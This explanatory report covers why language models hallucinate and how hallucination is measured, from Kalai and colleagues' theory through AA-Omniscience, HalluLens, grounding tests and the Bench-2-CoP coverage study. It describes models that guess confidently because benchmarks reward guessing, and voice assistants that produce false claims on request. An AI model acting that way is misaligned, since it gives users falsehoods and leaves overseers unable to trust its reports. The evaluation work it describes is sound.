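In a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces a "base model" that makes errors even if its training data contain none. They argue that later training could remove many of these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. They published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI.

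The argument about pretraining links errors in generating statements to errors in recognising valid ones. A model that assigns probabilities to texts can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those with high probability and rejecting the rest. If this method misclassifies many statements, the model must also generate many invalid ones.

To make this precise, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. The training data come from a distribution p that contains only valid texts. The model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

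err = p̂(E).

The judging task uses a test set in which half the texts are valid ones drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model accepts a text if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of the test set that it misjudges is err_iiv, with "iiv" standing for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability under p.

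The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the judge can go wrong:

1. It can accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model accepts it only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes this error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.
2. It can reject a valid text. Valid texts fill half the test set, so doubling this part of err_iiv gives the share of p that the model rejects. Apart from δ, the model itself gives the same total probability to the texts it rejects. The valid texts among them account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be errors.

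A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test set and δ is 0.02, its error rate when generating answers is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 17%.

A base model is likely to have a small δ because pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which rises when the model gives low probability to texts in the data. If δ were not zero, the model could lower its cross-entropy by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down, so training should push δ towards zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it does not contradict the theorem, because its δ is large.

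### Facts that appear once

No pattern lets a model work out one person's birthday from another's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete lower bound on the error rate from the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data. If this rate is 20% for birthdays, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

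According to an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, if 20% of the examples in a large sample appear only once, roughly 20% of new examples will concern something that was not in the sample. When the examples are people's birthdays, a model's errors come mainly from the unseen ones, for which a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples rather than of distinct facts. If 100 statements about birthdays cover 20 people mentioned once each and four celebrities mentioned 20 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 24 people appear only once.

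The full bound also subtracts several terms. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, this gives:

| Training examples about birthdays | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
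| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The rule that 20% implies 20% is thus a good approximation only for very large datasets.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to answer about as often as the writers of that data did, and those writers often knew things the model does not.

The theorem sets a minimum, so it doesn't explain every error. Country capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong, which fits the theory. But publications also tend to appear repeatedly, and models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest the model itself may cause these invented references, because a neural network is less reliable than a database.

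Miscounting letters is a clearer case of an error caused by a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

The proof assumes error-free training data and questions that follow the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic, but expect real conditions to raise the error rate. This is plausible, since models also copy mistakes from their data, although the theorem does not prove it. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

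### Why models keep guessing

Companies train base models further before release, and several of their methods reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so any guess that might be right, even a random birthday, scores higher on average than abstaining.

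"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

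q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t).

This is greater than zero when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9.

Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of two older OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with an average of −0.05 points per question against −0.56 for o4-mini. Both averages are below the 0 points a model would get by never answering.

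Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, so that models can adjust to it. They call this an "open rubric". To test the idea, they used a simple method for reducing hallucinations: a model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below shows the average score without the method and then with it:

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
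|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column supports their complaint about accuracy, because a developer looking only at that score would reject a method that reduces errors. But the method helps under a penalty whether or not the question states it, so the penalty alone is enough to reward this kind of caution. All four models also scored higher when the question stated the penalty, even without the method.

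Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helps when the question states that there is no penalty. That result is less impressive because they replaced the method there with a version that picks the better of two answers and never abstains. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they were still guessing too often.

### Objections to the theory

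It is easy to prove that common scoring methods reward guessing, but harder to show that this is the main reason hallucinations persist. Human feedback is another possible cause, and better benchmarks would not remove it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

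Liu and colleagues object that calibration cannot correct an agent's inaccurate representation of the world. A well-calibrated agent whose internal representation of a web page leaves out the "Submit" button might report that it is unsure how to continue, but it would still fail the task. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a theory of hallucination, since the agent has made no false claim.

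Yona and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. A model may be well calibrated and still unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it should answer only when its confidence is above 75%, it would abstain on every question and lose all its correct answers. The penalty rule encourages a model to withhold its errors but doesn't help it identify them.

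They estimate the cost with a simulation of a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has to reduce this to 5% by abstaining. The result depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, again measured by AUROC:

| AUROC | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

Published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, so the losses would be large. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should instead give uncertain answers and label them as such. This would preserve useful guesses, provided users pay attention to the warnings. It would not help with confident errors, such as those Simhi and colleagues found. Kalai and colleagues accept that classifying responses only as right, wrong or abstaining is too simple, and would like benchmarks to handle hedged answers too.

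### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a system would be of little use as a chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

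The opposing view relies on computability theory, which studies what any program can do in principle. Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that for any language model there is some possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) disputes their conclusion, arguing that not every error is a hallucination and that a model can avoid many wrong answers by answering "I don't know". It also cites a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. The two proofs are compatible because a model can fail on infinitely many possible questions that people almost never ask.

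Imamura shows that a system can avoid all errors about a formal theory, such as one for arithmetic, only by abstaining on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. The system can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", but no program can always finish, answer "yes" to every statement that the theory proves, and answer "no" to every statement that it refutes. Imamura derives the result from classical theorems and presents it as a worst case, so it does not show how often a chatbot must abstain on everyday questions.

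Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, reduces hallucination substantially, especially when the answer is written down somewhere. But a model can still misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between two of them, and retrieval doesn't help with tasks such as counting letters. When a search finds nothing useful, scoring that gives credit only for correct answers still rewards a guess. Yona and colleagues add that a model has to detect its own uncertainty to decide when to search.

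Hallucination is therefore not inevitable in the products people use, but a model that never hallucinated would probably have to decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can produce models that abstain more. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 2.6% for o4-mini. It also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have answered incorrectly. When it was instructed to make its best guess, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9 points. By abstaining, it gave up about a quarter of the correct answers it could have produced and avoided almost three quarters of the errors. This is encouraging, although we can't tell from the comparison which part of its training made it abstain more.

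A small model can also be good at abstaining. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, to 92% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But because every name was invented, a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score.

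Teaching a model when to abstain is harder than teaching it to say "I don't know". Yona and colleagues point out that fine-tuning usually relies on a fixed set of examples, while the model's knowledge changes during training. An example that trains the model to say "I don't know" about something it does know teaches it false uncertainty. There is also evidence that base models have well-calibrated uncertainty and that later training makes their calibration worse.

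Joglekar and colleagues (2025), cited by Yona and colleagues, trained models to confess their own misbehaviour. The models learned to confess to intentional safety violations but not to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally. Several studies they cite found that extended reasoning increased hallucination and made models worse at abstaining, although others found that reasoning models express their confidence better.

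They are more optimistic about training models to express uncertainty, which does not require a model to know whether it is right. But a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without using any signal of its own uncertainty. A test that only counted hedges would not detect this.

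## How the tendency to hallucinate is measured

On a test of factual questions, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Two models can change places depending on how an evaluator combines the three counts. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 45 |
| Wrong | 37 | 15 |
| Abstained | 6 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 45% |
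| Error rate | 37% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 37/43 = 86% | 15/55 = 27% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 30 |
| F1 score | 59% | 56% |

Model A knows more, so it ranks first by accuracy, but it also gives more than twice as many false answers as Model B. The error rate divides those false answers by all 100 questions. The hallucination rate divides them only by the questions the model failed to get right, so it better shows what a model does when it lacks the answer. In that situation, A nearly always guesses, while B usually declines. B ranks first if each wrong answer loses a point, as under the penalty rule with a 50% threshold.

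The F1 score in the last row is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. It equals twice the number of right answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google researchers, uses this formula. F1 places A slightly ahead despite its 22 additional errors, so a developer could reverse the ranking by choosing a different respectable score for the same answers.

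The hallucination rate can also be misleading. Suppose B learns the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it declined, and nothing else about it changes. It now has 75 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. It gives as many wrong answers as before, but its hallucination rate rises from 27% to 60% because there are fewer questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%.

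### Short factual questions

The most current results of this kind come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which removes questions that had become too easy or belonged to the public set, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the company's description of its methods, each model answers this version's 3,000 questions once, in its own words and without tools.

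The leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

A partly correct answer therefore lowers the rate, even though it may contain something false. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. These figures imply that it wrongly answered about 12% of the questions, or one in eight, on a deliberately difficult test. Its hallucination rate is much higher, at about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding), because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it failed to get right.

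Artificial Analysis (2026) published more precise figures for its two predecessors, which took the first version of the test:

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | About 12% | About 57% | 67 |

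The error rates follow from the other columns. Fable 5.1, for example, did not answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, and 72.6% of that share gives an error rate of 23.8%.

Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Their error rates must be even lower, since the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions they didn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 gives a false answer at least twice as often as either of them, but it also answers more questions correctly. Neither Gemini model is among the top three by net score, where third place is 64, so neither can have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

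Which behaviour scores higher depends on the formula. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite measure of ability, weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%. Fable 5.2 earns about 10 of those 15 points. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would earn as many with an accuracy of only 53%. This may help explain why Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first on AA-Omniscience in October, before Fable 5.2 came out.

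The tested OpenAI model closest to GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra, which was evaluated on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which guessed on nearly every question it could not answer correctly. Accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra did not hallucinate less simply by withholding correct answers. Together, these changes imply that the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by more than 40%.

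### Whether more capable models hallucinate less

The best models give fewer false answers than they did a year ago. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, even the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Fable 5.2 now gives between six and seven right answers for each wrong one. The questions have changed, but most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test can't explain the improvement.

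Much of the difference between models' scores on the test comes from how much they know. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's lead mainly to its higher accuracy, and noted that accuracy rises strongly with size among open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

The hallucination rate has not declined steadily. It rose by 9 percentage points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while accuracy and the error rate each rose by 1.8 points. Fable 5.1 attempted more of the questions (93.4%), which added about as many wrong answers as right ones, so the net score did not change.

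Comparisons between companies also show that a more capable model can hallucinate more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score of any model, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 when version 5 of the index came out. Yet Fable's hallucination rate is about 57% and Argon's is 4%. Argon's caution accounts for between two and three of its 50 points, so the index understates the difference in their other abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one of two reasons for that model's gains, so part of its apparent improvement in capability is a greater readiness to abstain.

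Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, at 1%. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the current version, at 8%. Neither model is likely to know much about the law or medicine in these questions, so both presumably decline to answer most of them.

At least among the leading models, more capable ones tend to have lower error rates, but capability is a poor predictor of the hallucination rate. That rate can change a lot from one release to the next, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

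### What search access changes

All of these models answered from memory, but people often use them with a search tool. Search mainly reduces the number of questions a model fails to answer correctly. If it supplied the right answer to three quarters of the questions that models A and B failed, and each model still guessed as readily on the rest, A's error rate would fall from 37% to about 9% and B's from 15% to about 4%. Their hallucination rates would stay at 86% and 27%.

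In practice, letting a model search could raise or lower its hallucination rate. The questions it still can't answer after searching are those with obscure or conflicting evidence, and it may answer them anyway because it found an irrelevant page. In the study of search agents described earlier, Nemotron almost never abstained in such cases. A test that allows search should therefore include questions that the available documents cannot answer, because otherwise a good search engine will hide a model's tendency to guess.

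A memory test also can't detect when a model misreads a document. For a product with search, an AA-Omniscience score is best read as a measure of how the model answers when the search fails or when it doesn't search.

### Questions about things that do not exist

An evaluator can avoid arguments about the right answer by asking about something invented. If the evaluator asks about the habitat of an animal that does not exist, any description is false, and the only good reply is to say that the animal does not exist or decline to answer.

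HalluLens has a task of this kind, called NonExistentRefusal. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, ran it with a language model as judge, which scored a response 1 if it rejected the false premise and 0 if it accepted it. They note that this measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify the invented statements. A model that accepts the premise in one vague sentence gets the same 0 as a model that makes up a page of details. As with the test of invented species names, a model could get a perfect score by declining every question. The task needs to be paired with questions about real but obscure things, so that excessive caution lowers a model's score.

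HalluLens supplies such questions in its second task, PreciseWikiQA, which draws short questions from Wikipedia pages. Its third, LongWiki, asks for long answers. A language model breaks each answer into separate claims, and a judge checks them against Wikipedia passages. The score combines precision, the share of claims with support, and recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a quota of 32:

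F1@32 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The quota stops a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing, but it can also reward an answer with more unsupported claims. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, so it scores 0.67. This ranking is wrong for someone worried about false statements, so evaluators who want to use LongWiki for point 4 should report precision separately.

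Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a model's own uncertainty reliably reveals its hallucinations. If it did, developers could monitor hallucinations without a reference answer for every question. They compared 46 measures of uncertainty on the three HalluLens tasks and on a set of document-based answers. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. They tested only three small, old models, two from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral, so the link could well be stronger in current models. Their result is still a good reason for developers to check an uncertainty measure on the task where they plan to use it.

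### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Other tests measure whether a model keeps to a document it is given. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, a model has to fulfil a request using a document in its prompt. Judge models reject answers that do not address the request and then check the rest for unsupported claims. The score is the share of answers that pass both checks. Vectara's leaderboard has models summarise documents, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of summaries in which a trained classifier finds content that the document does not support. The rate on AA-Omniscience has a different denominator, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

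Human readers labeled RAGTruth, the document-based dataset in Agnimo and colleagues' study. They marked every passage in a model's response that conflicted with the source or went beyond it, whether or not the passage was true. The study counted a response as hallucinated if it contained at least one marked passage.

Such all-or-nothing scoring penalises longer responses. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an unsupported claim, a ten-sentence summary has an 18% chance of failing, and a 50-sentence report has a 64% chance. Two models with the same tendency to hallucinate could get very different scores because one writes more. A rate per claim avoids this problem, although it counts an invented middle initial and an invented drug dose equally.

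Some newer tests of professional work are meant to count only the errors that matter. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, has 120 private tasks in which a model drafts legal documents from a set of source files. Three judge models check each draft against a list of requirements and against the sources. The model scores zero on a task if its draft contains a material hallucination, even when the draft meets every requirement. A law firm would treat an invented precedent similarly, but here the judge models decide what is "material". MLCR-AA, a test on medical records, requires that an answer be complete and contain no claim that contradicts the record. As worded, that rule would allow an invented detail about something the record doesn't mention.

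GDP.pdf has results for current models on 100 tasks based on long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 31% of its attempts. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high reasoning effort but 28.0% at the highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These are not hallucination rates, because a model also fails if it leaves something out. But they suggest that the best models are still far from reliable with long documents, and that longer reasoning doesn't always help.

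### Synthetic worlds and developers' own checks

Real documents and encyclopaedias contain errors and gaps, which makes some claims impossible to label. HalluWorld avoids this with synthetic worlds whose facts the evaluator has specified completely. In a made-up town with 20 residents, for example, the evaluator knows who lives where, what the model has seen and which questions it lacks the information to answer. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this means the evaluator knows both the reference world and the model's view of it exactly, so no claim has to remain "unknown". The evaluator can also generate a new town for every test, so a model can't have memorised the answers. However, a model may behave differently in a toy world than when a patient asks about a prescription.

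Developers can also check answers from real or realistic use. They can sample conversations from their products, then have people or a second model with search access look for false claims. Nobody outside the company has the same data, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to report. According to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report, Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, reached the lowest hallucination rate so far in internal tests of Google Antigravity, the company's coding tool. The report gives no rate, number of cases or definition of a hallucination. Two of Neon's sister models have the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience, which is consistent with the internal result because coding sessions and questions about law or history are different situations.

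### How much existing testing covers hallucination

In August 2025, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues concluded in *Bench-2-CoP* that hallucination was the best-covered entry in the Code's lists. They reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They left out pure coding and mathematics tests. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

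A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities the question tested. Human experts had already labelled a sample of 597 questions, and of the three models that Prandi and colleagues tried, Gemini agreed with the experts most closely. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 for propensities and 0.75 for capabilities.

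Prandi and colleagues found that, on average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the "tendency to hallucinate", 31.2% a lack of reliability and 17.2% discriminatory bias. A question could have several labels, so the shares total more than 100%. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, to replicate or improve itself, or to automate AI research. They conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence regulation requires.

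The conclusion about missing capabilities is convincing for these six benchmarks. The 61.6% needs more care. It can be rebuilt from the counts for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Labelled as testing hallucination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 115,700 | 88,648 | 76.6% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 58,492 | 4,018 | 6.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 10,962 | 9,094 | 83.0% |
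| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 2,330 | 35.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1,852 | 74.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 790 | 738 | 93.4% |

The unweighted average of the last column is 61.6%, so the figure is an average over whole benchmarks. It gives the 790 questions of TruthfulQA as much weight as the 115,700 of MMLU, and its denominator is all the questions rather than only the relevant ones. Pooling the questions instead gives a share of about 55%.

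A bigger problem is that most of the questions labelled as testing hallucination are ordinary multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which supplies 83% of the total. The model has to pick an option, and any wrong choice counts as a hallucination. Such a test can't distinguish model A from model B, because neither is allowed to abstain. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU mostly tests hallucination incidentally and mixes up a lack of knowledge with confabulation. They regard TruthfulQA as the most rigorous test of the six, but it supplies only 0.7% of the questions with this label. If we drop the label from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions mainly test knowledge and reasoning, the average falls from 61.6% to 22.7%.

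The labels for Humanity's Last Exam also look unreliable. Gemini marked 1,852 of its questions as testing hallucination and the same number as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", a label it gave to no question in the other five benchmarks. It is hard to believe that three quarters of an academic exam concern harmful conduct. Overall agreement with the experts could have been high despite this problem, because only 30 of the 597 questions in their sample came from this benchmark.

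Finally, the study does not cover all of point 4. Its list of nine propensities has only the shorter entry "Tendency to hallucinate", without misinformation or the obscuring of sources. The experts' mapping nevertheless assigns the hallucination questions to the risk of harmful manipulation. On this basis, Prandi and colleagues report 88.2% coverage of that risk and call the industry well equipped to measure misinformation. They calculated the percentage by adding the counts for five labels, so it includes some questions more than once. An exam question about chemistry is also very weak evidence of whether a model will help to mislead the public. The study shows that benchmarks contain many questions that a model could answer falsely, but far fewer of them measure a tendency to hallucinate.

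### The tests against the Code's own standards

Under the Code, signatories' evaluations of a model for systemic risk should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and a set-up that matches the model's expected use. Few public tests of hallucination meet all four standards, partly because meeting one can make another harder to meet.

A result has internal validity if it reflects what happened in the test rather than an artefact of the method. AA-Omniscience does fairly well on this measure. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published questions. But some of the Claude results may combine answers from two models, because Anthropic's Fable models can pass a question to another model when a safety filter flags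 it. Fable 5 did so on roughly 8% of Intelligence Index tasks, mostly scientific questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Artificial Analysis included those answers in its scores. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5.2 also includes the fallback model.

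Chance affects the hallucination rate more than it affects accuracy, because the rate is calculated only from the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.2 got all but about 630 of the 3,000 questions right, and with 630 questions, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, before accounting for rounding. As models get more answers right, a fixed set of questions measures less precisely what they do when they don't know the answer.

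Test questions need to be private so that developers don't train on them, but this makes results harder to reproduce. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and settings, but outsiders can't repeat the full test. It gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June, while the figures it published in September imply 43. A new run or a change of settings could explain the difference, which is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard. Synthetic worlds are the most reproducible option, because anyone with the generator can create new questions of the same kind.

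Short factual questions have limited external validity. AA-Omniscience is in English and covers six professional fields. Because it excludes easy questions, its rates describe how a model performs near the limits of its knowledge. They do not show that 12% of what Fable 5.2 tells its users is false. The test also gives all models the same kind of prompt, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the effect of different system prompts.

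Expected use depends on the product. A memory test suits a chatbot without search, a legal assistant needs something like Harvey LAB-AA, and a coding agent needs checks on what it reports about its own work. A provider that followed the Code would probably have to start with the systemic risk that concerns it, such as wrong medical advice at scale, and build a test with the same tools, instructions and types of question as in expected use. It would then have to report both the error rate and the hallucination rate, because the number of people who receive a false answer depends on the error rate, while the hallucination rate shows whether training the model to abstain could reduce that number.

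## Misinformation, lying and carelessness about truth

Misinformation need not be intentional, whereas disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. A liar says something they believe to be false and wants the listener to believe it.

The same claim can fall under different terms depending on who makes it. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for the damage, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Anyone who knowingly made up that accusation was lying, and the resulting articles were disinformation. A reader who believed them and told a friend was spreading misinformation but not lying. A chatbot that repeated the story would also produce misinformation. It would also be hallucinating if we judge its output against the facts, but not if we judge it against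 an article a user asked it to summarise.

### Three routes to misinformation

A model can make up a falsehood, repeat one from its training data or the web, or write one because a user asks for it, and each case needs a different remedy. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces invention, since many invented answers are guesses. It probably does less against repetition, because a false story that appears on several websites can seem well supported. When a user asks for a falsehood, the model has to decline or correct the claim.

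In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) prompted voice assistants to produce false claims as realistic audio. They ran the test for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and rates news sources. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. NewsGuard attributes Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news sources, but a comparison of three products can't rule out other explanations, such as stricter safeguards.

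Read literally, the Code's phrase "to produce misinformation" covers false claims that a model invents, repeats or writes on request. Since "hallucinate" already covers invention, the phrase adds most for repeated claims. Whether it should cover requested claims is doubtful, because the person asking usually knows that the claim is false, and another propensity on the list, using capabilities in harmful ways, fits better. Still, the voice assistants differed greatly in how often they complied with such requests, and providers can change this tendency, so a provider would need a good reason to leave requests out of its analysis.

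### Output as "bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to describe what chatbots write. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do, and what he says may be true. A student who has not read a novel but writes a fluent exam essay about it is bullshitting, even if every sentence happens to be right. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers made them to produce text that only appears to be concerned with it.

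One part of Frankfurt's account of bullshit fits chatbots badly. His bullshitter intends to deceive people about what he is up to, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater repeat in their *Correction* (2024) that they are "not confident" that chatbots have any intentions at all. The label "bullshit" therefore has to rest on chatbots' indifference to truth.

It is also doubtful that all models are indifferent to truth. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's abstentions removed a much larger share of its errors than of its correct answers. A wholly indifferent system would have lost both at the same rate. Calling a model indifferent is also of little use to an evaluator, because the label applies to the model's correct answers as much as to its false ones.

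It works better for models optimised for a purpose other than accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

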